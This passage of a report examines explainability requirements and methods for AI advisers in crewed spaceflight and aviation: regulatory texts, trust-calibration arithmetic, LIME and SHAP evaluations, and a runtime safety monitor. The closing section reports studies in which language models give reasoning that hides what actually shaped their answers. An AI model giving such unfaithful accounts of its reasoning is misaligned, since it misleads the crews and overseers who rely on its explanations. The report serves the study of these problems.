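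For operational explainability, EASA sets objectives on four points that NASA leaves open:

- **Content.** The explanation should be clear and let the user judge whether the decision or action is appropriate.
- **Level of detail.** This should suit the task, the situation, the user's expertise and how far users generally trust the system.
- **Timing.** The designer should decide when the explanation appears, according to how urgent the situation is and what the user needs. Users should also be able to ask for more.
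- **Validity.** The designer should ensure that the explanation given for an output is a valid one.

These objectives fit what operators say they want, and would allow the "Why?" button that air traffic controllers suggested. The objective on content is the most useful of the four because it defines the explanation's purpose. An explanation that makes every recommendation look sensible would violate at least the intent of that objective.

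The objective on validity is the closest these documents come to requiring faithfulness. It is also the hardest to demonstrate, because explanation methods can disagree about the same output. The objective on detail mentions trust only as something for the designer to consider beforehand, and nobody has to check afterwards whether the explanation made users' trust more or less appropriate.

In November 2025, EASA began to turn this guidance into rules with a proposal, NPA 2025-07. It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and acceptable means of compliance, which are methods EASA would accept for showing that a company meets the specifications. The proposal is a consultation document, so it is not binding either.

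### The EU AI Act and the US approach

The EU AI Act is binding law, but it applies to aircraft only indirectly. Article 13 requires developers of high-risk AI systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing such a system can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. This requirement is unusual in naming a bias that explanations can make worse.

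Articles 13 and 14 do not apply directly to aircraft and other products covered by EU aviation safety law. Article 108 amends the main aviation safety regulation so that the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components. An aircraft manufacturer's obligations will start only when aviation rules that reflect Articles 13 and 14 take effect, so EASA's proposal matters more to it than the Act's general deadlines for high-risk systems.

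The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took a different approach in its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, which is advisory. The roadmap favours working within the existing certification system and introducing AI step by step, starting with lower-risk uses. It distinguishes software that has finished learning before approval from software that continues learning in service. Like NASA's display appendix, it warns against describing AI as if it were a person. It sets no requirements for the content of explanations to pilots.

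Existing FAA rules include some related requirements. Section 25.1302 of the federal airworthiness regulations, which is binding for large passenger aircraft, requires information for the flight crew to be clear, unambiguous and precise enough for the task. Equipment must also behave predictably and let the crew intervene. A system that never gives reasons could meet all of these requirements, as long as pilots could tell what it was doing and what it would do next. This standard has been sensible for most cockpit automation, but it is less adequate for a system whose main output is a judgement about what has gone wrong.

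The table compares the main texts. NPA 2025-07 is left out because its content may change before adoption.

| Text | Status | What must be shown | To whom | When | How compliance is verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-STD-3001 Vol. 2, Rev. F | Binding on NASA programs, subject to tailoring | State, projections and limits; explanations, rationales and consequences | Crew or other operator | Whenever there is time to intervene | The program has to show compliance; the explanation requirement names no test |
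| NASA-STD-8719.29 | Binding where NASA's human-rating procedure applies it | Faults, vehicle condition and health data | Crew, and in some cases the ground | During the mission | Evidence for human-rating certification, including checks of manual-control displays in a cockpit |
| HEOMD-003, Rev. B | Binding on NASA's deep-space programs, with exceptions such as Orion | As above | Crew, anywhere in the cabin | In time to respond to the fault | Every "shall" needs a method of verification |
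| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Advisory | Valid explanations that let users judge an output | Pilots, controllers and other end users | According to urgency, with more on request | The applicant shows EASA how it met the objectives |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Binding, but indirect for aircraft | Capacities, limits and what is needed to interpret the output | Organisations using the system and the people overseeing it | With the system's instructions and during use | Through future aviation rules |
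| FAA section 25.1302 | Binding for large passenger aircraft | Clear information and predictable behaviour | Flight crew | As the task requires | Certification of the aircraft design |

### Calibration is an aim, not a requirement

The clauses on automation and explanations in these texts do not require anyone to measure whether trust is calibrated. NASA mentions calibrated trust in its rationales, and the AI Act mentions automation bias, but a developer could comply with either text without counting how often people follow wrong advice.

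Human judgement is precise enough to regulate, and NASA has long done so for manual flying. When nothing has failed, a spacecraft under manual control must achieve "Level 1" handling qualities on the Cooper-Harper scale, which means a rating of 1, 2 or 3 from the pilots who evaluate it. The human factors standard also includes a usability questionnaire and a table of maximum rates for design-induced errors. A requirement on calibration could similarly set a limit on a scale rating or an error rate.

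Researchers have not agreed on what appropriate trust is, so there is no agreed way to measure it. A regulator that tested systems with a trust questionnaire would reward them for being trusted, whether or not that trust was warranted. Error rates are a safer test because they can get worse when trust increases.

### A requirement that somebody can test

"The system shall explain its recommendations" has the same weakness as V2 10170. An inspector can only check that some text appears on the screen. Here is one way to rewrite it for the scrubber adviser, with numbers that are illustrative and come from no standard:

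> For every fault in an agreed test set, the adviser shall display the following within two seconds of its recommendation: (1) up to three readings that most influenced the diagnosis, and the age of each; (2) the next most likely cause, and a check that would distinguish it from the diagnosed cause; and (3) the time remaining and the next worst outcome under each option. If the fault is outside the adviser's tested range, the adviser shall display that fact instead of a diagnosis.

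Engineers can verify most of this by running the test set and looking at the screen. They also need to check that the explanation is faithful. One test is to replay each fault with a cited reading replaced by a normal value. If the explanation cites pressure readings, changing them should alter the diagnosis or noticeably lower its confidence, more than changing an uncited reading would. This test isn't perfect, because two sensors can carry the same information, but it would catch a fabricated explanation.

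Neither check shows that the explanation helps a crew, so the requirement needs a second part stating that trained crew members using the adviser shall follow fewer than 20% of its wrong recommendations and reject fewer than 20% of its right ones.

Suppose 20 people each handle ten simulated faults, and the adviser is right about eight of each ten, giving 160 right recommendations and 40 wrong ones. If people followed seven of the 40 wrong ones, their rate would be just under the 20% limit, but that could easily be luck. If their true rate were exactly 20%, they would follow three or fewer about 3% of the time, and four or fewer about 8% of the time. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below the limit, the test should therefore allow at most three. By the same reasoning, they could reject at most 23 of the 160 right recommendations.

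The calculation treats every decision as independent, which overstates the strength of the evidence. One very trusting person could account for two of the three permitted mistakes, so a test would need more people or a method that allows for differences between them. It would also need a comparison group without explanations, since a skilled crew might pass while ignoring them. Even then, the test could include only faults that somebody has thought of.

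Even so, the test would be much harder to pass than the current requirement. Both crews in the hundred-fault example would fail the test by a wide margin, but the adviser whose explanations led its crew to follow more wrong advice could still comply with V2 10170.

Programs would probably object to the cost of running 200 simulated faults with trained people to test a single display. They could spend less by testing only the faults where a wrong repair would be irreversible or would use up the last spare. NASA has also begun to assess trust alongside technical maturity. With the US Space Force and the National Reconnaissance Office, it helped develop the Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels, an advisory scale that rates autonomous systems on both readiness and trust. Even if a system rated highly, a program would still need to count how often a crew follows wrong advice.

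## Why an explanation might or might not calibrate trust

NASA requires explanations because it expects operators who understand a system to trust it about as much as they should. This fits Lee and See's theory in *Trust in automation* (2004), which gives good grounds for expecting explanations to help. But an explanation can help a crew tell good advice from bad only if it tends to look different when the advice is wrong. The crew also needs enough time and knowledge to notice the difference.

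### The case for explanations

Lee and See consider trust appropriate when it matches what the automation can do. Trust should fit the system's overall record, but it should also rise and fall with the system's capability, which they call *resolution*, and apply to the right function at the right time, which they call *specificity*. Operators need both to discriminate between advice they should accept and advice they should reject. For example, a commander might trust an adviser on life support but not on navigation, and trust it less than usual today because a pressure sensor failed this morning.

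In this theory, people adjust their trust better when they know about a system's performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does and how well it has done it so far. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is what its designers built it for. For the scrubber adviser, performance might be a record of 80 right diagnoses in 100, process might be comparing pressure readings with those from past valve failures, and purpose might be diagnosing problems with valves and blowers, not leaks. An explanation of one diagnosis mostly gives information about process.

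An explanation is valuable when the system's track record is short. A Mars crew would probably face only a handful of urgent faults, too few to show how reliable its AI adviser is. Even a long record would not show whether the system is right in a particular case, as Cancro, Pan and Foulds (2022) point out in *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*. If a system was right in 99% of tests, the user still doesn't know whether the present case is among the 1% it gets wrong, or whether it resembles the test cases at all.

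Cancro and colleagues treat trust calibration as a decision about each recommendation. They list seven kinds of information that could support it, including similar past cases, how much each input influenced the advice, and what change in an input would have altered it. For a crew, the most useful kind may be a warning that today's readings are unlike the training data. Without it, "85% confident" could come from software whose training data included nothing like the current fault.

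Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, turned similar ideas into a model for designing displays. It sorts what an operator might need to know about an *agent*, meaning software or a robot that acts with some independence, into three levels:

- **Level 1** covers what the agent is doing: its current state, its goals and the action it proposes. For the scrubber, this might be "Recommend replacing the selector valve."
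- **Level 2** covers why, including the agent's reasoning and the constraints it considered. This might be "Pressures match a stuck valve; one spare on board."
- **Level 3** covers what the agent expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain the forecast is. This might be "Repair takes three hours; carbon dioxide reaches the limit in nine to eleven."

An operator can have one level without the others. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome, so even a model meant to promote transparency would omit the reasons in some emergencies. They also expect extra information to increase the operator's workload, though software can offset some of the increase by doing calculations.

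Chen and colleagues want transparency to help people better tell when an agent is reliable, and don't expect it to raise trust in general. If a display reveals that an agent is unreliable, people should trust the agent less. The model also allows for an operator who rightly overrides bad advice but then makes the wrong correction, which better explanations of the original advice might not prevent. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, a later review by Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018), concluded that the model is effective for calibrating trust.

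Lee and See are more cautious. They warn that having the right information available does not guarantee appropriate trust, and they advise designers to "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." People judge a system partly by reasoning about it, but also by what it resembles and how it makes them feel. In one study they cite, pilots were more likely to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) applies this to explanations. An adviser that talks like a pilot may earn the trust people give to pilots, regardless of what it says. Explanations can also encourage overreliance when they contain no meaningful new information.

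### What a sound-looking explanation is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much an explanation can tell an operator. Suppose that an adviser is right 80% of the time and that an operator judges each explanation either sound or unsound. Let *a* be the share of right recommendations whose explanations look sound to her, and *b* the share of wrong ones. When an explanation looks sound, the chance that the advice is right is

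0.8*a* / (0.8*a* + 0.2*b*).

Suppose a system gives the right recommendation for 80 of 100 faults, and its explanations look sound for 90% of the right recommendations and 60% of the wrong ones. Then 72 right recommendations and 12 wrong ones would come with a sound-looking explanation, so a recommendation with such an explanation would be right 86% of the time. The other 16 recommendations would have explanations that look unsound, and eight of them, or 50%, would be right.

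The table compares this explanation with a worse one and a better one. The last column gives the number of correct outcomes if the crew follows only advice that looks sound. As in the earlier example of a hundred faults, a crew that rejects a recommendation finds the right answer only if the recommendation was wrong. Following every recommendation would give 80 correct outcomes.

| Looks sound when advice is right | Looks sound when advice is wrong | Chance advice is right if it looks sound | Chance advice is right if it looks unsound | Correct outcomes in 100 |
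|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 80% | 80% | 74 |
| 90% | 60% | 86% | 50% | 80 |
| 90% | 10% | 97% | 31% | 90 |

An explanation that looks sound as often when the advice is wrong as when it is right is useless for judging the advice, however much people like it. A crew that used such an explanation to decide whether to follow the advice would do worse than a crew that never read it, because they would reject good advice at random.

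In the 60% row, the explanation contains information, but a crew that uses it gets no more faults right than a crew that follows all the advice. Advice that looks unsound still has a 50% chance of being right, so following it and rejecting it are equally likely to be correct. The explanation becomes useful if following wrong advice is worse than rejecting right advice. If it is twice as bad, following all the advice causes 40 units of harm (20 errors at two units each), while following only sound-looking advice causes 32.

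The chances in each row also average out to 80%. An operator who already knows how reliable the adviser is should trust some recommendations more after reading the explanations and others less, with no change on average. If an operator's average trust rises, either she had underestimated the adviser or the explanations have misled her.

These figures apply only while the adviser is right 80% of the time. If unfamiliar faults lowered its accuracy to 60%, a sound-looking explanation in the 60% row would mean a 69% chance that the advice was right. A crew that had learned to expect 86% would trust the advice too much, and the explanation might give no sign that accuracy had dropped.

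### How much overreliance is the operator's fault?

An operator who followed only advice that looked sound would still follow 12 of the 20 wrong recommendations in the 60% row. This is severe overreliance by the usual definition. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that this definition is unfair to people because it judges reliance by how a case turned out. They prefer to judge whether the operator relied on whichever was more likely to be right, herself or the AI, given what she could know. If she is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999%, it is sensible for her to accept its advice when unsure, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong.

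This is a fair way to judge an operator, but the people running a mission also have to know how often wrong advice gets through. Counting the wrong recommendations that a crew follows is still the right way to test the whole system, provided that nobody treats the count as a measure of the crew's carelessness. The count also shows what an explanation has to achieve. In the 10% row, a crew that judged only by explanations could meet the 20% limit suggested earlier for a NASA requirement, but in the 60% row it could not.

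Fok and Weld also show that people who can always tell whether an AI is right can still get poor results. In their hypothetical example, the AI is right only 10% of the time. With its help, a person who is 80% accurate alone reaches 82%, and one who is 50% accurate alone reaches 55%. Like the less accurate person, a crew near Mars might correctly reject the AI's diagnosis but be unable to find a better one.

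### Explanations a crew can check

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps with a decision only as far as it lets a person verify the answer. They give two reasons why most explanations do this badly, matching the two kinds of error in the table. Wrong advice can come with a credible explanation. Right advice can also come with a bad explanation, which leads the operator to reject the advice or at least work the problem out again.

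Solving a maze is an example of a task where explanations work. Finding the way out is slow, but if an AI draws its path on the maze, anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. This check can confirm that a path is valid, but a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no way out.

Another of Fok and Weld's examples helps show why diagnosis is harder. In it, a maze has three exits, and one is recommended as the nearest. A path to that exit proves that it is reachable, but not that the others are farther away. Fok and Weld conjecture that an explanation would help only if it showed the shortest path to each exit. Similarly, an explanation that "the pressures match a stuck valve" is of limited use if they match a dead blower equally well. It would need to show what each cause predicts and where the predictions differ.

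Explanations clearly helped people and AI together outperform either one alone in only five of the past experiments that Fok and Weld tabulated. Those five were the ones where Fok and Weld judged that the explanations let people verify the AI's answer. This supports their theory, but they made those judgements after the results were known, so a new experiment would be a better test.

They also argue that faithfulness matters less than verifiability for a single decision. An adviser might diagnose a stuck valve in a way nobody can follow, then offer a separate argument for the diagnosis. If the crew can test that argument by commanding the valve and feeling whether it moves, they can settle the question regardless of how the software reached its answer. Their claim seems right when a decisive check exists. When none does, an unfaithful explanation can lead the crew to check something irrelevant.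 They might confirm that the pressure readings are accurate and feel reassured, although the diagnosis didn't depend on those readings. Faithfulness also matters to a crew trying to learn in which situations the adviser fails.

### What checking costs

People may not check an AI's answer even when they can. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose that people choose, not always consciously, between doing a task themselves, verifying the AI's answer and simply accepting it. They weigh the effort of each option against what they stand to gain. An explanation changes the choice only if it makes verifying noticeably easier. For example, checking an AI's calorie estimate for a meal by going through its list of ingredients takes about as much work as making the estimate, so many people won't bother.

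For a crew, checking is worthwhile roughly when

chance the advice is wrong × chance the check reveals it × loss avoided > cost of the check.

Suppose the scrubber adviser is wrong 20% of the time, a needless repair wastes 30 hours of crew time, and a check would catch 90% of the adviser's errors. Checking then saves an average of 5.4 hours, before subtracting the time the check takes. This estimate leaves out false alarms, which matter little when there is time to look again. If the crew had to diagnose the machine from scratch, which might take six hours, they would be better off accepting the advice. If the explanation pointed to a decisive check that takes half an hour, they should do it. The explanation is then useful even if the crew can't learn from reading it whether the advice is right.

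By the same arithmetic, checking becomes less worthwhile as the adviser improves. If the adviser were right 99% of the time, the average saving would fall to about 16 minutes, which is less than the half hour the check takes. A sensible crew would stop checking and would then miss nearly all of the remaining errors. Checking would be worthwhile again only if it prevented a much larger loss, such as the loss of the only spare valve.

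Vasconcelos and colleagues offer their account as an alternative to the view that overreliance comes from biases in human thinking. On that view, people fix on the first answer they see, or trust advice more simply because it comes with an explanation. If bias is the main problem, an interface might make people wait or commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. If the main problem is the time and effort that checking takes, making checks quicker and easier should be enough. Both probably contribute. The health care professionals in van der Waa and colleagues' triage study skipped explanations because they were short of time, which fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' account. But the crew has to estimate the chance of error before it can decide whether a check is worth the effort, and a fluent explanation may distort that estimate.

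### Two minutes and two days

Suppose a fast leak gives a crew about two minutes to act. The adviser recommends closing one of two hatches and is right 80% of the time. Every ten seconds of delay lowers the chance of success by two percentage points. Whenever the advice is wrong, the other hatch is the right one, so the table's assumption about rejected advice holds exactly.

Reading a paragraph of reasons takes 30 seconds, which loses the crew six points. If the reasons look sound in 60% of the cases where the recommendation is wrong, as in the middle row, the crew gains nothing from reading them and would do better to close the recommended hatch at once. Glancing at a separate pressure gauge beside the hatch takes ten seconds, which loses two points. If the gauge is as informative as the explanation in the 10% row, checking it adds ten points, for a net gain of eight. Checking is therefore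 worthwhile in an emergency only if it is very quick and reveals most errors.

The National Academies committee distinguishes *display transparency*, a real-time view of what a system is doing, from *explainability*, which gives the reasons for an action or recommendation afterwards. It also expects people under time pressure to decide mainly from the real-time display, and explanations to improve the understanding they bring to later decisions. The reasons for choosing a hatch would then belong in training and later review, where a crew could learn, for instance, which sensor failures lead the adviser to pick the wrong one. Some researchers doubt that people in demanding military operations can evaluate an AI system at all while acting.

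With two days to decide, the crew can read the explanation, compare causes and test the valve. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, similarly think that having a person approve every action is better suited to decisions that are far apart in time, such as planning a trajectory. When people can't decide fast enough, Hobbs and Li recommend that the software act under a person's supervision.

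But two days is enough time to ask Earth. Even at the greatest distance, the ground team could reply many times and do much of the checking itself, with help from the adviser's explanation. A crew probably most needs onboard explanations for faults that leave more than a few minutes to respond but less than the 40 or so it takes to get an answer from Earth. The first half hour of the replayed cooling failure falls in this range, and the crew would be too busy then for anything but quick checks.

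### Predictions for the experiments

These arguments lead to predictions that could turn out to be wrong:

1. If explanations look much the same for right and wrong advice, they will not improve discrimination. Any increase in reliance will apply to both kinds of advice.
2. When people already know how reliable a system is, useful explanations will lower their trust in some recommendations and raise it in others. A rise across the board will mostly reflect persuasion.
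3. Explanations will reduce overreliance most when the task is hard but the explanation is easy to check. Higher stakes should also make people check more.
4. People who know enough to recognise a bad reason will benefit more than novices given the same explanation.
5. Under time pressure, lengthy reasons will do little for the decision at hand, though they may improve later ones. A quick independent check could help immediately.
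6. If cost is the main cause of overreliance, making a check cheaper will reduce it without any further prompting. If people still accept wrong advice when the check takes seconds and the stakes are high, bias is the better explanation.

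## Technical tests of what explanation methods deliver

Some explanations, such as a printout of the rule that triggered an alarm, are certain to be faithful, but they cover only what engineers wrote down in advance. Methods for explaining software trained on data can cover more, but in tests they often point to the wrong readings or omit what led to the answer. Very few of these tests show whether an explanation looks different when the advice is wrong, which is what a crew most needs from it.

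### Rules, fault trees and likelihood scores

The simplest diagnostic software follows rules such as "if the valve should be open and there is no airflow, suspect the valve". Its explanation is the list of rules that applied, which shows an operator how the software got from the readings to the diagnosis. A *fault tree* presents the same kind of knowledge in a diagram, with the failure at the top and branches leading down to possible causes. Branches meet at an "or" where any one cause is enough and at an "and" where several must occur together. An astronaut can follow a branch and check each step.

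Rules and fault trees run quickly on modest computers, and their explanations are faithful because they consist of the steps that produced the diagnosis. Rules and fault trees fail when a fault doesn't fit the engineers' model of the machine. For example, a tree with no branch for particles in a valve can't identify them as the cause.

Software built on engineers' models has flown on uncrewed spacecraft. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, report that NASA's Remote Agent controlled the probe Deep Space One for a total of 24 hours without human supervision. A small satellite called ASTERIA later used a model of its own hardware to estimate the hardware's health. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lunar-Bench*, describe such systems as rigid, hard to scale and dependent on handcrafted models.

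*Likelihood scores* rank possible causes, so operators can see what else might explain a fault. Suppose that when a scrubber stops, the cause is a stuck valve 50% of the time, a dead blower 30% and a faulty sensor 20%. Readings like today's occur in 60% of valve faults, 40% of blower faults and 10% of sensor faults. Multiplying the two percentages for each cause gives 0.30, 0.12 and 0.02, and dividing these by their total, 0.44, gives scores of 68%, 27% and 5%. Daphne, a research AI assistant for diagnosing spacecraft faults, shows a likelihood score for each cause it suggests.

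These scores always add up to 100%, even when the true cause is not on the list. If today's readings were a hundred times less likely under all three causes, the scores would still be 68%, 27% and 5%. A display should therefore also show how well the best candidate fits the readings. NASA requires decision aids to report problems beyond their capability, and a poor fit would be one way to recognise them.

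### What LIME and SHAP compute

Software that has learned from data usually has no rules that people can read, so feature attribution methods test how its output depends on its inputs. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Explainable Machine Learning for Spacecraft Actuator Fault Detection*, Narayan and Martin describe and test two widely used methods of this kind, LIME and SHAP.

LIME makes many altered copies of the current readings and runs the software on each. It then fits a weighted sum of the readings to the results, and the weights become the explanation. Copies closer to the real readings count more in the fit. A copy at distance *d* counts in proportion to exp(−*d*²/σ²), where σ sets how quickly its influence fades. A copy at distance σ counts 37% as much as an exact copy, and one at 2σ counts 2% as much.

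The weights show an operator which readings would affect the diagnosis most if they changed slightly. They are misleading when a simple sum describes the software badly, for instance when the software raises an alarm only if two readings are abnormal together. Because the copies are random, two runs on the same fault can give different weights.

SHAP answers a slightly different question: how much did each reading raise or lower the fault probability, compared with a typical case? It uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The score for reading *i* is

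φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S of readings that leaves out *i*, including the empty set. M is the total number of readings, |S| is the number in S, and f(S) is the fault probability when the software has only the readings in S. The last bracket is the change in that probability when *i* is added to S. The factorials weight the terms so that the sum is the average change over every order in which the readings could be added.

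Suppose there are two sensors, A and B. The software estimates the fault probability as 0.10 with neither reading, 0.40 with A alone, 0.20 with B alone and 0.90 with both. The readings can be added in two orders, each with a weight of one half.

| Order | What A adds | What B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 |
| B, then A | 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
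| Average | 0.50 | 0.30 |

A receives 0.50 and B receives 0.30. Together they account for the whole rise of 0.80, from 0.10 to 0.90.

These SHAP scores show how much each sensor reading contributed to the software's conclusion, which may be wrong. They do not establish the cause of a scrubber fault. Sensor A would still receive 0.50 if it were broken and reporting a false pressure. Even when both sensors work, a stuck valve may be causing the abnormal pressures, and correcting the readings would not free it.

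The scores also don't show how the readings combine. On their own, A adds 0.30 and B adds 0.10. The other 0.40 appears only when both are present, and SHAP splits it equally between them. Different software that gave a fault probability of 0.60 with A alone and 0.40 with B alone would produce the same scores, 0.50 and 0.30. If the crew found that sensor B had failed and removed its reading, the fault probability would fall to 0.40 with the original software but only to 0.60 with the other, and they could not tell from the scores which to expect.

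Most software can't run with a reading missing, so SHAP fills the gap with typical values from a set of background data. The resulting combination of readings may be physically impossible, such as full airflow through a closed valve, and the scores depend on which background data the designers chose. Calculating exact scores can also take a lot of computation, because twenty readings have more than a million possible subsets. A version called TreeSHAP avoids most of this work for software built from decision trees.

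### The University of Maryland's test

Narayan and Martin tested both methods on faults they had planted themselves, so they knew the causes. They used Basilisk, a spacecraft simulator, to model an uncrewed craft with six thrusters and three reaction wheels, which turn a spacecraft by changing their spin. In one scenario, the craft had to turn to a set orientation and hold it against a small disturbance. In another, it approached an inactive target from 100 metres away. The approach had an easier version, in which all flights started from the same position and orientation, and a harder one with random starts.

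Each faulty flight had one fault, which weakened a thruster or wheel by a chosen amount for a chosen time. So the readings that should matter were the commanded and actual output along the faulty axis. A *random forest*, which combines many decision trees, learned from 15 flights and then had to detect the fault in another. Narayan and Martin ran LIME and SHAP on its correct detections and generally calculated their statistics from 1,000 faulty test flights per scenario.

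When approaches started from the same position, LIME placed at least one relevant reading in its top three in 73% of flights and SHAP in 82%. With random starts, these rates fell to 60% and 64%. LIME ranked a relevant reading first in 45% of flights in the turning scenario, 36% in the easier approach and 27% in the harder one. SHAP did so in 41%, 49% and 32%.

Chance alone would produce fairly high top-three figures. If the software had 12 readings and three were relevant, a random ranking would put at least one relevant reading in the top three 62% of the time, and would put one first 25% of the time. The real number of readings varied from flight to flight, so these percentages are only a rough guide, but they suggest that the explanations for the harder approach may have been little better than guesses.

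Narayan and Martin also compared the full set of scores with an ideal set, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two sets are proportional and 0 when they have nothing in common. The table shows the averages beside the detector's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the detector misses faults or raises false alarms. Three features counted toward a flight's difficulty: a weakened part that kept at least half its strength, a fault that began late, and software that had ten or more readings. Easy flights had at most one, medium flights two and hard flights all three.

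| Scenario | Difficulty | LIME | SHAP | Detector's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning | Easy | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Turning | Medium | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Approach, same start | Easy | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Approach, same start | Medium | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Approach, same start | Hard | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Approach, random start | Easy | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Approach, random start | Medium | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
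| Approach, random start | Hard | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.23 |

Both methods mostly got worse as faults became subtler and the detector weaker, although LIME did slightly better on the medium turning flights than on the easy ones. A crew would presumably most want help with subtle faults, since a thruster that has stopped completely is easier to notice. Average scores also fell, from 0.67 to 0.48 for LIME and from 0.71 to 0.54 for SHAP, when Narayan and Martin accepted only the faulty part, not its command signal, as the right answer.

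A low score does not show which part of the system failed. If the detector has learned to watch an irrelevant reading, a faithful explanation should point to that reading, but this test would mark it wrong. Narayan and Martin take the close match between SHAP's results and the detector's as a sign that SHAP is more faithful than LIME. They may well be right, but the replay test suggested earlier for the scrubber adviser would check this more directly.

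The test's most serious gap for calibrated trust is that it includes no false alarms. It gives some idea of how often explanations look right for correct detections, but doesn't measure how often they look just as convincing for false ones. It also involved no operators, though laboratory experiments outside flight have studied how people use such scores.

### Counterfactuals and similar past cases

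A *counterfactual* explanation identifies a small change in the readings that would have changed the output. The crew can use it to see how the diagnosis would change if a sensor were wrong. In the two-sensor example, suppose the software raises an alarm when the probability exceeds 0.50. Removing A's reading lowers the probability to 0.20, and removing B's lowers it to 0.40, so either change would cancel the alarm. SHAP gives A a much higher score, but the alarm depends on both sensors, so an astronaut who saw the counterfactuals would know to check B as well.

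Counterfactuals are faithful in a narrow sense, since anyone can change the input and rerun the software to check them. However, they describe what the software would do, not what the machine would do. The smallest change that alters the output may also be impossible, such as a pressure drop at one gauge that doesn't affect the next gauge on the same pipe. There may be dozens of possible changes, so a designer has to choose which to show. The most useful ones for a crew would involve a single reading that someone can check by hand.

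By seeing similar past cases, the crew can learn whether a problem has happened before and what it was. The software finds the archived cases with readings closest to the current ones and displays them with what engineers eventually found. If seven of the ten closest cases were stuck valves and three were dead blowers, the crew learns the likely cause and the main alternative. They can also read how people responded to each problem.

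A method that explains a diagnosis by showing the closest past case will always find one, even when nothing in the archive resembles the current fault, so the display also needs to show how closely the case matches. A new vehicle would have few cases of its own. In the 2013 cooling failure on the space station, the valve's history existed only on the ground, and an onboard archive would have to include such records. The cases faithfully explain a diagnosis only if the software used them to make it. If a neural network made the diagnosis and a separate program found the cases, the cases are better described as independent evidence, which may be more useful to the crew than an explanation.

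### Records of when a safety monitor stepped in

In the US Air Force Research Laboratory's Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space programme, a neural network that nobody can fully explain flies a simulated satellite near another one. A separate safety monitor checks each command before it reaches the thrusters, and the operator learns when and why the monitor stepped in.

Hobbs and colleagues express each safety limit as a function *h* of the satellite's state, which must stay at zero or above. For a minimum separation of 20 metres, *h* could be the distance in metres minus 20. The monitor passes on unchanged any command that keeps within every limit. If a command is unsafe, one design switches to a simpler backup controller, while another calculates the safe command closest to the network's command by minimising the squared difference between the two. The limits cover things such as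 speed near the other craft, battery charge and keeping sensitive instruments pointed away from the Sun.

The prototype interface has a timeline that marks each intervention and the limit that triggered it. In the example Hobbs and colleagues show, the monitor intervened to keep a minimum distance from another spacecraft. Operators can change a limit, switch it off or raise its priority, and they can open a help card that explains how it works. The interface also previews the trajectories that different versions of the network would produce.

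These records are faithful, because the limit shown on the screen is the one that changed the command, and they are easy to check against the distance or battery reading. But they explain the monitor and not the network, so an operator would learn that the distance was too small but not why. A monitor also cannot report a hazard that nobody wrote a limit for, and a faulty distance sensor would produce a clear, faithful and wrong record.

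In the programme's training experiments, networks that trained alongside a monitor but were not penalised when it intervened came to depend on it in risky situations. Operators could therefore also use the timeline to spot a rising number of interventions, which may mean that the network is facing situations it cannot handle alone, even if each intervention succeeded.

The monitor is one of the few explanation methods timed on realistic space hardware. Most versions needed less than two milliseconds per decision on commercial and radiation-tolerant processors. Hobbs and colleagues have not yet tested whether the interface helps operators calibrate their trust, but they plan a study with experienced spacecraft operators. A crew could use a similar monitor for docking, but it would help less with diagnosis, because a wrong diagnosis does not violate a simple limit.

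### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can answer almost any question about its advice in plain words, including "Why not the blower?" and "What should I check first?" It produces these answers as it does any other text, by predicting what comes next. Many models also write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer. This text can influence the answer, but it may omit other factors that influenced it.

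By 2025, researchers had repeatedly found unfaithful reasoning in models, mostly by planting hints. In a typical test, they add a hint to a question, such as a note suggesting the answer, and check whether the model changes its answer without mentioning the hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) instead changes parts of real prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. It found many more cases of unfaithful reasoning, as well as actions that nobody could have predicted from the reasoning, even though the reasoning contained no false statements. On one small open model, tools that inspect the model's internal workings did no better than reading the transcript.

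In earlier work that it cites, researchers asked models whether X was greater than Y and then whether Y was greater than X, and some models answered yes to both. An astronaut could run the same check by asking an adviser whether a stuck valve is more likely than a dead blower, then asking the reverse. Two yeses would show that at least one of the accompanying explanations was worthless, though consistent answers would not prove that either explanation was faithful.

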